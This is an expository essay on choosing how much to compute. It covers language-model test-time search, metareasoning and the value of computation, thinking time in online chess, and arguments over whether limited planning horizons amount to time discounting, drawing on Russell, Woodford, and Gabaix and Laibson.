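Developers of language models face a similar choice when they spend extra computation on a question. They can have a model write many independent answers and select one, which is a broad search one step deep. Or they can have it think for longer or revise an earlier answer, which is a deep search with one option per step. Independent answers can't build on each other. The advantage of working in sequence, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), is that later steps can build on intermediate results.

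*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that mixes breadth and depth. At each point it either requests a fresh answer or refines an existing one, using the scores so far to estimate how well each choice is likely to turn out. In programming contests, it scored answers by running them on public tests. With GPT-4o, it beat both independent attempts and a tree search with five branches per step at most limits on the number of model calls, up to 128. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods performed about equally up to 64 calls, after which the two best versions of the mixed search did better. These comparisons count only calls, but a call that refines an answer also has to process the earlier answer and its test results, so equal numbers of calls can require different amounts of computation.

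Revision does worse than independent attempts when there is no choice of branches. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent attempts with chains of revisions on 30 competition mathematics problems and 167 programming problems. Independent attempts were more accurate at equal numbers of answers. They include a final selection among all the answers, and a gap remained when the chains had this step too. Longer inputs did not explain the gap either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens (units of text) of irrelevant code before a question left accuracy about the same.

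The main cause seems to be that models explore less after seeing an earlier answer. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.96 within chains and 0.88 across independent attempts. The model also thought much less before each revision, averaging fewer than 2,000 thinking tokens when it could see all its earlier programs. A chain of near-copies has many steps but explores few new possibilities. It also uses less computation than independent attempts that produce the same number of answers.

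One long attempt can take more computation than several short ones of the same total length, which makes it difficult to compare them properly. In standard language models, the computation for relating each token to the others (attention) grows with the square of the length, so eight attempts of 12,500 tokens need an eighth as much of this computation as one attempt of 100,000. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) gives this growth as the reason for dividing a large budget among parallel threads, each of which checks and refines its own answer over several rounds.

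*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares eight short attempts with one long attempt on three sets of programming problems. Which does better on measured time and energy depends on the test.

| Problem set | More accurate | Time and energy |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | Nearly equal: the eight came within 0.2 points of the one | The eight used about 2.3 times less |
| HumanEval+ | One long attempt, by 1.3 points | The long attempt was 1.64 times faster and used less energy |
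| LiveCodeBench | Eight short attempts, by 1.3 points | Similar |

The benefit of breadth also depends on whether the planner can recognise the best answer. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five low-cost models and counted every call against the budget, including calls to judge answers. On programming problems, writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more public examples raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on average. Writing three programs and asking the same model to pick one lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Across 500 runs, the model's choices gave 376 correct submissions, while choosing from the same programs by public examples passed gave 453. Most of the loss came from runs in which the judging stage returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those runs would have turned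 the loss into a gain of 3.6 points.

On mathematics problems, which have no public tests, using three answers and a judge raised accuracy by 4 points. Revision made little difference in mathematics or programming, but only two of the models could run it, and it often used much less than its allowance.

Extra attempts with a weaker model can also be worse value than a single attempt with a stronger one. With three attempts and a judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of the 60 mathematics problems at 17.6 cents each, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 in a single attempt at 10.3 cents each. At DeepSeek's half-price rate, its cost falls to 8.8 cents, making it cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

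When a model operates apps, its actions change the environment, so it can't make several complete attempts and keep the best. Yang and colleagues instead had models draft several plans and carry out one. This lowered average accuracy by more than 4 points, but two of the models often failed before carrying out any plan, so the result is weak evidence about the value of comparing plans. Reviewing progress every two steps didn't help either, and it reduced the number of tasks that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed from 78 to 55 out of 160.

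## Choosing each computation by what it is expected to gain

On one view, an agent should choose each computation by how much it is likely to improve the decision, and no fixed search shape is right. A rule such as "two options per step" or "every legal move to six plies" fixes the shape before the agent has learned anything from the search. A chess player who sees one clearly winning move should stop thinking and play it. If two moves look about equally good and one of them leads to a complicated position, the player should think more about that move.

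*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968. That year J. E. Matheson treated the choice of computations as a decision problem, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling chess search in this way. Good later called the result "type II" rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In 1987 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz studied algorithms whose answers improve the longer they run, which lets an agent repeatedly check whether more time is worthwhile. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then modelled thinking as a sequence of decisions, which led to their *Do the right thing* (1991).

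### The value of a computation

A computation is worth doing if it should improve the choice by more than it costs:

value of computation = expected value of the best option after computing − value of the best option now − cost of computing.

Suppose option A is worth 10 and the agent estimates option B at 8. Without further thought it takes A. Now suppose computing would show B to be worth 4 or 12 with equal chance. Half the time the agent would still take A and gain nothing, and half the time it would switch to B and gain 2. The average gain is 1, so the computation is worth doing only if the time and other resources it uses are worth less than 1. If computing would instead show B to be worth 7 or 9, the agent would take A either way, so it would gain nothing from its more accurate estimate of B.

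Checking the option that already looks best can also be useful. If A is equally likely to be worth 7 or 13, the agent would gain 1 by switching to B after seeing a 7, so the average gain from checking is 0.5.

The value of examining an option depends on which other options are available, so an agent can't rely on a fixed ranking of how much thought each option deserves. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a risky option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and a safer one 0.25 or 1.75. The agent can find out the value of either, but each check reduces its reward by 0.2. With only these two options, it should check the risky one first, for a net gain of 0.05, compared with 0.0125 if it starts with the safer one. Adding a third option worth exactly 1 changes the order. The agent should now check the safer one first, for a net gain of 0.2 rather than 0.1375, because it can take the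 third option if the safer one turns out to be worth only 0.25.

### Gains that take more than one computation

The formula above assumes that the agent will act immediately after the computation. Russell and Wefald used this single-step assumption in a program for the board game Othello. They report in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) that the program soundly beat an alpha-beta search with the same leaf evaluation while examining significantly fewer positions. But choosing where to search also takes time, and Frank points out in *Rational partial state-graph search* that the result doesn't show that the program plays better with the same computing time.

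Russell and Wefald also showed that the single-step assumption does not always hold. Suppose that B's estimated value of 8 depends on two unknown factors, each equally likely to raise or lower it by 2, and that each computation resolves one factor. The first computation would move B to 6 or 10. Neither is better than A, so an agent that looks one computation ahead expects no gain and stops. But if the first computation moves B to 10, the second would move it to 8 or 12, for an average gain of 1. If each computation reduces the agent's utility by 0.2, the agent should do the first, and do the second only if B has risen to 10, for an expected net gain of 0.2.

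*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement from doing it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for every computation in the sequence. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late, because whenever it selects another computation, the best policy also continues.

There is sometimes a limit on how long an agent should think. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and the agent knows nothing about the other's success rate. If each sample lowers the agent's utility by a thousandth of the value of a success, the agent should never take more than 247 samples. Other problems have no such maximum. If the second option's success rate is either one third or two thirds, and each sample lowers utility only slightly, the agent should keep sampling while the numbers of successes and failures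 stay nearly equal. This could take any number of samples, though longer runs are less likely.

A better approximation than the one-step rule is to consider any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. This would detect the gain in the two-factor example. In simulations with 25 options by Hay and colleagues, it had the smallest total loss of any rule they tried, including a penalty for each sample. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty shrank, because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change the choice.

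A related method played the board game Go against a standard search that chooses simulations using a rule from slot-machine problems. A gambler loses money on bad pulls, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so the borrowed rule avoids weak-looking moves too much. It also doesn't determine when to stop simulating. The new method estimated how much further simulations could change the first move, stopped when the estimate was low, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. On a small board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of games. The stopping threshold was chosen by trying several values in the same set of games, so this figure may be slightly too high. The advantage was smaller when the programs had very few simulations or a great many.

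### Choosing what to compute also takes computation

An agent that calculated the value of every possible computation could easily use more computation than the decision justifies. It would also have to decide whether that calculation was worthwhile, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, note that choosing the best computations is often harder than the original problem. Researchers face the same difficulty, and *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) cites a 2022 study by Callaway and colleagues as an example of work that computing limits have confined to small problems.

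An agent can use an approximation such as the one-step rule, or it can learn in advance which computations to choose. *Learning to select computations* treats the agent's beliefs as states and its computations as actions that each carry a penalty, so methods for learning how to act can also learn which computations to choose. The agent then does most of the computing before it faces any decisions and reuses the result for all of them, though a learned policy may do badly on problems unlike those it was trained on.

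Russell and Subramanian change what the agent's designer should optimise. Their standard, bounded optimality, applies to programs instead of single actions or trains of thought. If L is the set of programs that a machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected result of running program l on that machine in environment E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = the l in L with the highest V(l, M, E).

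Time the program spends deciding what to compute lowers its result like any other delay, so it does not need to be counted separately. The best program may well choose its computations by a crude rule if a better rule would take too long to apply.

A program is boundedly optimal if it has the best expected results of all the programs its machine can run. Some program can always meet this standard, unlike the perfect rationality of standard decision theory. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory could hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament conditions, but nobody knows which one. There is no general method for finding the boundedly optimal program, though Russell and Subramanian find it for some simple tasks.

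### Why the cost of delay is not impatience

In one of those tasks, a machine reads the addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. In a small example, the machine has three procedures that differ in speed and quality, where quality is the expected reward if the letter is still there when the procedure finishes. The table gives each procedure's expected reward under three kinds of time pressure.

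| Time needed | Quality | Known deadline at 10 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any moment up to 10 seconds | No deadline, but each second costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The slowest procedure is best when the deadline is known to be ten seconds. When the deadline is uncertain, the five-second procedure is better, because the slowest would finish too late 70 per cent of the time. Neither choice reflects a preference for earlier rewards, since a correctly sorted letter is worth the same whenever it arrives.

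Russell and Subramanian treat deadlines and time costs as features of the task. Even a patient agent loses when an opportunity expires while it thinks, or when it has to pay a taxi to wait. To distinguish these losses from impatience, one can remove the deadline and the charge for time. A patient agent would then choose the seven-second procedure, while a sufficiently impatient one would still accept a worse result to have it sooner. Other models discount the payoff itself by the time spent computing, which makes impatience harder to distinguish from the task's time costs.

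### Thinking time in chess

Thinking longer about a move in online chess leaves less time for later moves, and a player whose clock runs out loses. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed 519 million moves from about 12.5 million games on Lichess. Most earlier studies had used much simpler tasks and assumed a penalty for thinking without measuring it.

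One study used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the benefit of thinking in a position. It measured the difference in the chance of winning between the move Stockfish chooses after looking one ply ahead and the best move it finds after looking about fifteen plies ahead. In one position, the shallow search captures a pawn with the queen, but the deeper search finds that this allows the opponent a winning attack and offers a trade of queens instead. The benefit of thinking is large in that position, and it is zero in positions where both searches choose the same move.

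In all 11 time settings, players thought longer when the benefit of thinking was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their thinking time to the benefit more than weaker players did, but the difference was modest.

A player can't know the result of thinking before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player could expect, based on how much further thought might change the value of each of five plausible moves. This estimate predicted thinking times better. Players took longer when it looked as though further thought might change their move, even when it would not have. The estimate still relies partly on hindsight, because the researchers used the deep search to determine how uncertain each move's value was.

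Researchers measured how much using time lowered a player's chance of winning by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Each extra second used on a move lowered that chance more than the one before, and the effect was larger when little time remained. Thinking time should therefore grow with the benefit of thinking, but less than proportionally. If the loss grew with the square of the time used, for example, four times the benefit would justify only twice the thinking time. Players' thinking times roughly followed this pattern, and players with more time left thought longer.

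The evidence that players weigh costs is weaker than the evidence that they respond to benefits. Someone who followed the measured costs would speed up as the clock ran down, but players were slowest with a moderate amount of time left and faster at the start and end. Memorised openings may explain the fast start. People also tend to take longer over harder choices, with the extra time tailing off as difficulty rises, and this could produce the same pattern even if players don't weigh costs.

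In a follow-up, *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) compared players who faced the same position with different amounts of time. They used two common positions, with more than 12,000 moves in each. In the first, deeper search did not improve on the shallow choice, and in the second it raised the chance of winning by about 0.15. Players in slower games thought longer in both positions, but the increase was much steeper in the second. Moves improved only in the second position, mostly among weaker players, and the improvement levelled off once players had enough time. Because the study used only two positions, other differences between them could explain part of the result. Players also choose their own time settings, so slow games may attract different people.

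### Language models with a shared budget

Reasoning models can spend many tokens on a hard question, but they may not be able to decide which questions are worth the tokens. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with 50 exams of each length. Each model saw all the questions and their point values at once and had one token budget for the whole exam. It could answer in any order, skip questions and return to them later.

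The table gives correlations between the tokens a model spent on a question and two features of that question. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a negative correlation with position means that later questions got fewer tokens. The last column compares the exam score with the score the same models got when each question came separately with an equal share of the budget.

| Questions in exam | Tokens and position in the exam | Tokens and point value | Shared budget compared with equal split |
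|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 2.6 points higher |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.04 | 0.4 points lower |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 5.0 points lower |

Models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and ran short of tokens for the later ones. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80 per cent of the questions in the shortest exams but only 40 per cent in the longest. They and the two larger models, versions of DeepSeek-V4, took almost no account of how many points each question was worth.

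Fan and colleagues also gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, to measure which ones it could solve and how many tokens each took. In ten-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, the overlap between the questions a model worked on and those that offered it the most points per token was no greater than chance would predict. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with up to 40,960 tokens for each. A model can't predict exactly how many tokens a question will take, but the exams showed the point values.

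Working in order was close to the best policy when the easiest questions came first and carried the most points. The two DeepSeek-V4 models still largely worked in order when the same questions came hardest first, and their scores fell by 16 to 19 points on average. Asking models to plan their budget helped them reach more questions. In 20-question exams, the smaller models' coverage rose from 40 to 54 per cent, but they still took little account of point values.

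Poor rationing may not explain the whole five-point loss in the longest exams, because giving the questions separately also stops them from interfering with one another. All seven models came from the DeepSeek and Qwen families or combined the two, so other developers' models might ration better. In a smaller test of four of the models on programming questions, the order of work followed the order of the questions even more closely, with a correlation of 0.99.

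## The view that a short planning horizon is a form of discounting

A planner that can't search far ahead often acts as if it gave little weight to the distant future. Tim Tyler argued around 2011 that this is a kind of discounting, in comments under a post about research careers on the online forum LessWrong. His main example was computer chess. Weak programs often seem to favor short-term gain over long-term results. They fall for their opponents' sacrifices and miss winning sacrifices of their own. Tyler thought this happened because they search only a small part of the tree near the present position, and their fast leaf evaluations don't make up for what the search misses.

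Suppose that giving up a queen forces checkmate on the seventh ply. A program that searches four plies and then counts pieces finds only that it is down material worth 9 pawns, so it rejects the move. If it searches seven plies, it plays the move. Tyler thought that agents of all kinds likewise become more future-oriented when they have more resources. He didn't claim that all discounting arises this way, and he accepted that an agent could also value later outcomes less for their own sake.

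### Caring less or computing less

Tyler's correspondent thought chess was a bad example, because a win in 50 moves is worth as much as a win in 5. Tyler replied that programs do prefer a quicker mate and that their values are more complex than simply winning. This reply is weak, because a preference for quicker mates may only stop a program from putting off a win forever, and a leaf evaluation is an estimate of who is winning, not a goal in itself. But the objection also helps Tyler's case, because if the value of a win doesn't depend on when it comes, a weak program's short-sightedness must come from its search, which makes it a clear case of as-if discounting.

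The correspondent's main objection was that Tyler had reversed cause and effect. How much an agent cares about the future comes before any question of how it should plan. An agent that doesn't care about the distant future may not bother to predict it, but failing to predict it doesn't make an agent stop caring.

An agent may search only a short way ahead because its computation is limited or because it discounts later rewards. Giving it more computation would show which. If it valued all steps equally, it would search further ahead as its computation increased, but with a discount factor of 0.9 it would gain almost nothing by searching beyond 44 steps, even with unlimited computation.

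The correspondent also denied that a limited computing budget has to shorten the horizon. An agent can switch to a less accurate method that needs less computation and still take the whole future into account. A leaf evaluation is supposed to estimate the result of the complete calculation. Someone who estimated lifetime pleasure by adding up only the pleasure of the next few years would never go to school to earn more later.

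Tyler answered that estimates made with little computation are poor, and that an agent can't replace them with better ones because it lacks the resources. An agent with a million computing cycles a second can't look 150 plies ahead in the board game Go, however much it cares about the result. It has to reduce both the breadth and the depth of its search, and with less depth it looks less far into the future.

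A full search of 150 plies is infeasible, since even with two options per step it would take about 10^45 evaluations. But a planner can also play out complete games at random and count the wins. A million evaluations, one per position, cover 6,666 lines of 150 moves. If there are 250 possible first moves, each gets 26 lines, and the estimate of how often it wins has a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Results from random play are also a poor guide to results from good play. These estimates are bad, as Tyler said, but they cover the whole game.

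A bad estimate doesn't have to favour the near future either. Piece counting does in the queen example, because it counts the lost queen but not the attack that follows. For some problems, the planner doesn't need to search at all. One formula gives the value of savings at a fixed interest rate, and it is as easy to apply to a hundred years as to ten. The correspondent had such problems in mind, and Tyler agreed that they exist alongside problems where more computing helps.

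### The cut-off as a set of weights

When another commenter claimed that uncertainty has roughly the same effect as discounting, the correspondent asked that commenter for a worked example of the mathematics, adding that Tyler had backed the same claim only with metaphor. Tyler then described how programs prune their trees, but acknowledged that this was not mathematics. The formal link is simple, though. Suppose an agent wants the largest possible total of rewards r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on, without any discounting. If its search stops after H steps and it values everything beyond at zero, it will maximise

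r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H.

An agent that plans only H steps ahead maximises the same sum as an agent with unlimited computation that gives a weight of 1 to every reward up to step H and 0 to every later one. The two agents would make the same choice in any single decision.

A search that stops at random leads to exponential discounting. If the search continues past each step with probability γ, a reward t steps away has an average weight of γ^t over many searches. The mathematics is the same as for the robot that may break down at any step.

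The match with exponential discounting holds for the average of many searches, but not for each decision. Suppose the agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after five steps. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 values the later reward at 5.9 and always waits. An agent that searches once before deciding, with a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step, finds the later reward 59 per cent of the time and takes the smaller one otherwise. To behave like the discounter, it would have to average the results of many searches before choosing.

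A fixed cut-off also produces the wrong kind of preference reversal. Hyperbolic discounters become less patient as rewards approach, but someone who planned exactly 30 days ahead and ignored everything later would become more patient. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she would choose the $100 because the $110 falls outside her planning horizon. On the thirtieth day, both rewards would fall within it, and she would prefer the $110.

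Averaging over searches with different stopping rates could produce a hyperbolic curve, by the same mathematics as Sozou's result about an unknown hazard. But the rates would have to vary in a particular way, and a limited budget gives no reason to expect that.

### Number of options and length of delay

With 1,000,000 evaluations, an agent can look 19 steps ahead if each step has two options, but only 4 if each has 30. The table lists the discount factor that gives the same effective horizon as each depth.

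| Options per step | Steps searched | Matching discount factor | Matching discount rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 0.95 | 6% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.92 | 9% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.83 | 20% |
| 30 | 4 | 0.75 | 33% |

The agent, its budget and the delay per step are the same whether there are two options per step or 30. But an observer who inferred time preference from these choices would conclude that the agent was about six times as impatient with 30 options as with two. A reward at the fifth step counts fully when there are two options per step and not at all when there are 30. An agent with a pure time preference would give that reward the same weight in both cases.

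A delay adds almost no computation for an agent that plans by search if there are no decisions to make in the meantime. If a bond pays out in ten years and no choice before then affects the payment, the agent has only one branch to follow and can count the payment in full. Someone with a pure time preference of 5 per cent a year would value it at only 61 per cent of that. A search limit therefore resembles discounting only where a longer delay also brings more branching, as it does in chess and many careers but not in a savings account that the owner leaves alone.

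### Patient households with short plans

The match also depends on the planner giving no value to what lies beyond its search. Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, describes households that plan only a few periods ahead but don't ignore the rest. His model borrows its structure from programs that play chess and Go. Each household works out its spending for the current period and the next k, then uses a value function learned from experience to judge the wealth it would have left. With no uncertainty, it maximises

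u(C₀) + β × u(C₁) + … + β^k × u(C_k) + β^(k+1) × v(B),

where C is spending in each period, u is the satisfaction from spending, B is the wealth left after the plan and v is its learned value. The household's patience is its discount factor β, which is separate from its planning horizon k. Changing one leaves the other as it was.

A household can even set k to zero and still provide for the distant future. Suppose it has savings of 100, including interest, and earns 10 a quarter. There is no inflation, β is 0.99 and the interest rate offsets the discounting. In a stable economy, the value function it has learned leads it to spend 11 and save 99, which grows back to 100 by the next quarter. It can repeat this indefinitely without ever planning beyond the current quarter. An impatient household facing the same interest rate would run its savings down. A household that planned only for the current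 quarter and had no value function would spend all 110 at once.

Woodford notes that if people could learn a completely accurate value function, cutting their plans short would do no harm. They would only need to compare the situations they could reach next. But people learn by averaging over past experience, which forces them to group situations into broad classes. The value function therefore misses details of the present situation, and forward planning is useful because it can take those details into account for the next few periods.

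Short plans matter most when something new happens. Suppose the central bank announces that it will follow an unusual policy for 12 quarters and then return to its normal one. Households and firms that plan three quarters ahead take account of the policy for the current quarter and the next three. Their value functions leave out the rest, because they have no experience of such an announcement. At first, they respond exactly as people with unlimited foresight would to a policy lasting four quarters. Once four quarters or fewer remain, their response is the same as it would be with unlimited foresight. (The comparison assumes that people with unlimited foresight expect the economy to return to normal as soon as the policy ends.)

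People who were only impatient would take all 12 quarters into account but give the later ones less weight. Woodford's households don't account for the later quarters because those quarters lie beyond their planning horizon and are unlike anything that has happened before. If a policy change lasts long enough, households learn new value functions that reflect it.

Woodford's model also has a version of the random cut-off, in which planning horizons vary across the population. A share (1−ρ)ρ^j of households and firms pl ​ans j periods ahead. If ρ is 0.75, a quarter of them plan only for the current period, about 19 per cent plan one period ahead, and the average horizon is three periods. Adding up everyone's decisions gives the same equations as the standard model with unlimited foresight, except that ρ multiplies each expectation about the next period.

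In the standard model, inflation today depends on how far people expect output in later periods to differ from its level if prices adjusted freely. A difference s periods away is weighted in proportion to β^s. When people's planning horizons vary, the weight is proportional to (βρ)^s instead. With a β of 0.99 and a ρ of 0.75, the weight on a difference eight quarters away falls from 0.92 to 0.09. The economy as a whole responds to news as if people discounted it steeply, although their patience is unchanged and each person has a fixed cut-off. People's responses can be averaged in this way because the model's equations are approximately linear.

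In a stable economy with correct value functions, the factor ρ doesn't affect behaviour, whereas a lower β would. Nor would finding a factor like ρ in economic data show that people cut their plans short, because, as Woodford points out, the economist Xavier Gabaix obtained the same factor from a model in which people plan over an infinite future with distorted beliefs about it.

### Discounting the time spent computing

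*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) applies discounting in a different way, to the time a player spends computing its move. It multiplies the player's payoff by (1−δ)^t, where t is the number of computing steps and δ is the share of the remaining payoff lost per step. The player has no external time limit, but it stops when the likely gain from further computing is smaller than the loss from discounting. The method applies even to games in which each player moves only once, where there are no later rewards to discount.

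Their main example is a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, before any discounting. Standard game theory predicts that Bob will always win, because it ignores the work of factoring. Suppose instead that Bob's payoff halves with every second he spends computing. Factoring the number is then worth 1.41 to him if it takes half a second and 0.5 if it takes two seconds. If he gives up immediately, he gets 1, so he should try only if he expects to finish within a second.

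Fortnow and Santhanam show that the likely winner depends on how hard factoring is, when the penalty for each computing step shrinks towards zero and Bob's speed advantage is not too large. If factoring is easy, Bob wins in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. If factoring is hard for typical numbers, there is also an equilibrium in which Alice sends a long random number and Bob gives up at once. Bob can still win in another equilibrium, but Fortnow and Santhanam expect Alice to win because she moves first.

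The amount a player loses per step of computation depends on the speed of the player's computer as well as on patience. In one of Fortnow and Santhanam's examples, two players are equally patient, and each one's payoff halves every second. One computer performs a million steps a second and the other a million million. A calculation of a billion steps would take the slower machine about 17 minutes, by which time the payoff would be worthless. The faster machine would finish in a thousandth of a second, and its owner would lose 0.07 per cent of the payoff. Fortnow and Santhanam therefore describe the discount rate as "either an index of patience or of computational power", depending on the situation.

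Fortnow and Santhanam justify their approach by appealing to the time preference that economists already assume, but they discount a prize according to how long the player spends computing, whereas an ordinary discount factor depends on when the prize arrives. In their model, two prizes that take the same amount of computing to win lose the same share of their value, even if one arrives tomorrow and the other in ten years. When one player moves first and has to wait for the other before the game is decided, they don't discount the first player's prize for the wait, because that player can do other things in the meantime.

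Discounting for time spent computing can still lead to a short search. Suppose an agent has ten options at each step and its payoff halves with every million evaluations. It keeps 93 per cent of the payoff after a full search of five steps, 50 per cent after six and 0.1 per cent after seven. Searching seven steps instead of six would be worthwhile only if it made the expected payoff, before discounting, about 500 times larger. The agent will almost always search six steps or fewer, even if all its possible rewards arrive on the same day.

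## The view that limits blur the future without making it matter less

Limited computation can make an agent's estimates of later rewards less reliable even when it looks far ahead, whereas a short search ignores everything after some step. A sensible agent gives unreliable estimates less weight, so its choices may look impatient even if it cares equally about every date.

Böhm-Bawerk came close to this idea when he asked how a pleasure that no one has felt yet can motivate anyone. He answered in *The Positive Theory of Capital* that people can't feel future sensations but can anticipate them in imagination, and he thought they undervalue what they imagine. This undervaluation was one of his three explanations for interest, along with the expectation of more plentiful goods and the greater output of slower production methods (Bernholz, 1993, *The Importance of Böhm-Bawerk's Theory of Capital*).

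Pigou argued that future pleasures seem smaller because we foresee them poorly. His evidence was that past pleasures also seem smaller the further away they are, setting aside our tendency to forget unpleasant incidents. Impatience wouldn't shrink pleasures that are already over, but a general weakness in picturing distant events would. The argument is only suggestive, since memory and imagination could fail for different reasons. It also doesn't explain why picturing a pleasure poorly should make it seem smaller rather than larger.

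### Why a noisy estimate shrinks

The economists Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, a working paper they first circulated in 2017, offer an explanation. Their agent is perfectly patient. It doesn't know the value u of a future reward, but it can simulate the reward mentally and obtain an estimate

s = u + error.

The errors are normally distributed and average zero, so the simulation is as likely to be too high as too low. The agent also has a prior, which is what it knows about rewards of this kind before simulating one. For example, it knows the average value of a trip to Philadelphia, μ, and the variance of those values, V, which measures how much they differ from trip to trip. The values are also normally distributed.

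The agent combines the two by starting from the average and moving part of the way towards the simulation:

estimate = μ + w × (s − μ).

With a weight w of 1, it takes the simulation at face value, and with a weight of 0 it ignores the simulation. If N is the variance of the error, the average squared error of the estimate is

(1 − w)² × V + w² × N.

If the weight on a simulation is too low, the estimate misses real differences between rewards, and if it is too high, the estimate picks up too much noise. The best weight is w = V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the rewards and N is the variance of the simulation noise. The noisier the simulation, the closer the estimate stays to the average reward.

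Gabaix and Laibson's main assumption is that the noise grows with the delay. If each period of delay adds an independent error of the same size, N is proportional to the delay t, and

w = 1/(1 + at),

where a is the noise variance added per period, divided by V. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting. An unknown hazard can produce the same curve, but here the agent is certain to survive and collect the reward.

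Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who spots a pothole in the distance. Swerving costs 2 and hitting this pothole would cost 4, but most potholes cost about 1 and are hard to judge from afar. If she gives her own impression a weight of one tenth and the rest to the typical cost, she will on average expect damage of 1.3, so she drives on. Her estimate was reasonable but wrong, and her choice doesn't show that she cares less about damage a few seconds away.

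When the prior mean is zero, the agent values a reward at u/(1 + at) on average. Gabaix and Laibson prove that if an economist wrongly assumed that the agent knew the true values and fitted a discount function to its choices, the economist would recover exactly this hyperbola.

The shape of the curve depends only on how the noise grows. If present rewards were noiseless and all future ones equally noisy, the agent would discount every future reward by the same fraction, whatever the delay. For the agent to imitate an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9, the noise variance would have to reach 1.9 times V at ten periods, 193 times V at fifty and almost 38,000 times V at a hundred. Gabaix and Laibson find such rapid growth implausible, and they show that the discount rate falls with delay whenever the noise variance grows at a steady or slowing pace.

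### Preference reversals without a wish for commitment

Suppose a is 0.1, the prior mean is zero, and the agent can have 10 now or 15 ten periods later. The table shows the average value the agent assigns to each reward, both in this case and when both rewards are twenty periods further away.

| When the rewards arrive | Average estimate of the 10 | Average estimate of the 15 | Chance of choosing the 10 |
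|---|---|---|---|
| Now, or in 10 periods | 10.00 | 7.50 | 69% |
| In 20 periods, or in 30 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 47% |

The average estimate is higher for the early reward when it is available at once, and higher for the later one when both are far off. The last column assumes that V is 100, which means rewards typically differ from the average by about 10. Individual simulations vary, so the agent won't always make the same choice. Gabaix and Laibson write that all agents would take the early reward once it was available, but their own choice formula implies that only 69 per cent would do so here.

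A hyperbolic discounter who foresees that she will switch to the reward of 10 has a reason to lock in the reward of 15 while she still prefers it. Gabaix and Laibson's agent has no such reason, because it expects to know more later. If it faces two rewards drawn at random from the prior, it gets 4.9 on average by choosing when the early reward is available, but only 3.0 by choosing twenty periods beforehand. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Myopia and discounting* (2017), calls this benefit of waiting the option value of deferring a decision.

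An observer who knew the true values might still want to commit the agent to a choice in advance. The agent picks the 15 over the 10 53 per cent of the time when both are far off, but only 31 per cent once the 10 is available. By then it can see the 10 clearly but still shrinks its estimate of the 15 towards zero. But the agent can't tell that deciding late does harm in this case, so it has no reason to give anything up to commit itself early.

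Gabaix and Laibson note that people rarely buy products whose only purpose is to restrict their later choices. This fits their model, but it would also fit hyperbolic discounters who don't foresee that their preferences will reverse. With experience, people with a self-control problem may come to recognise it, like the 50-year-old in the paper who finally deletes a chess app from his tablet to stop himself playing, whereas people with blurred foresight would learn to forecast better and become more patient without wanting any restriction.

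### Skill, information and what the agent values

More computation makes Gabaix and Laibson's agent more patient. Averaging n independent simulations divides the noise variance, and therefore a, by n. With two simulations, the agent in the example values the 15 at 10 and is indifferent between the two rewards. With four, it values the 15 at 12 and waits. Intelligence, experience with similar choices and time to think should reduce discounting, while distraction should increase it. With full information, the agent would not discount, whereas an agent with a pure time preference would still favour the earlier reward.

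Expertise also helps to distinguish blurred foresight from outside risk. A novice and an expert face the same danger that a borrower will default, but the expert can better judge what a repaid loan would be worth to her. Experience reduces the blur, but it could raise or lower perceived risk, since a merchant may discover that a customer is less reliable than he thought. Researchers can also ask people how likely they think a promised payment is to arrive.

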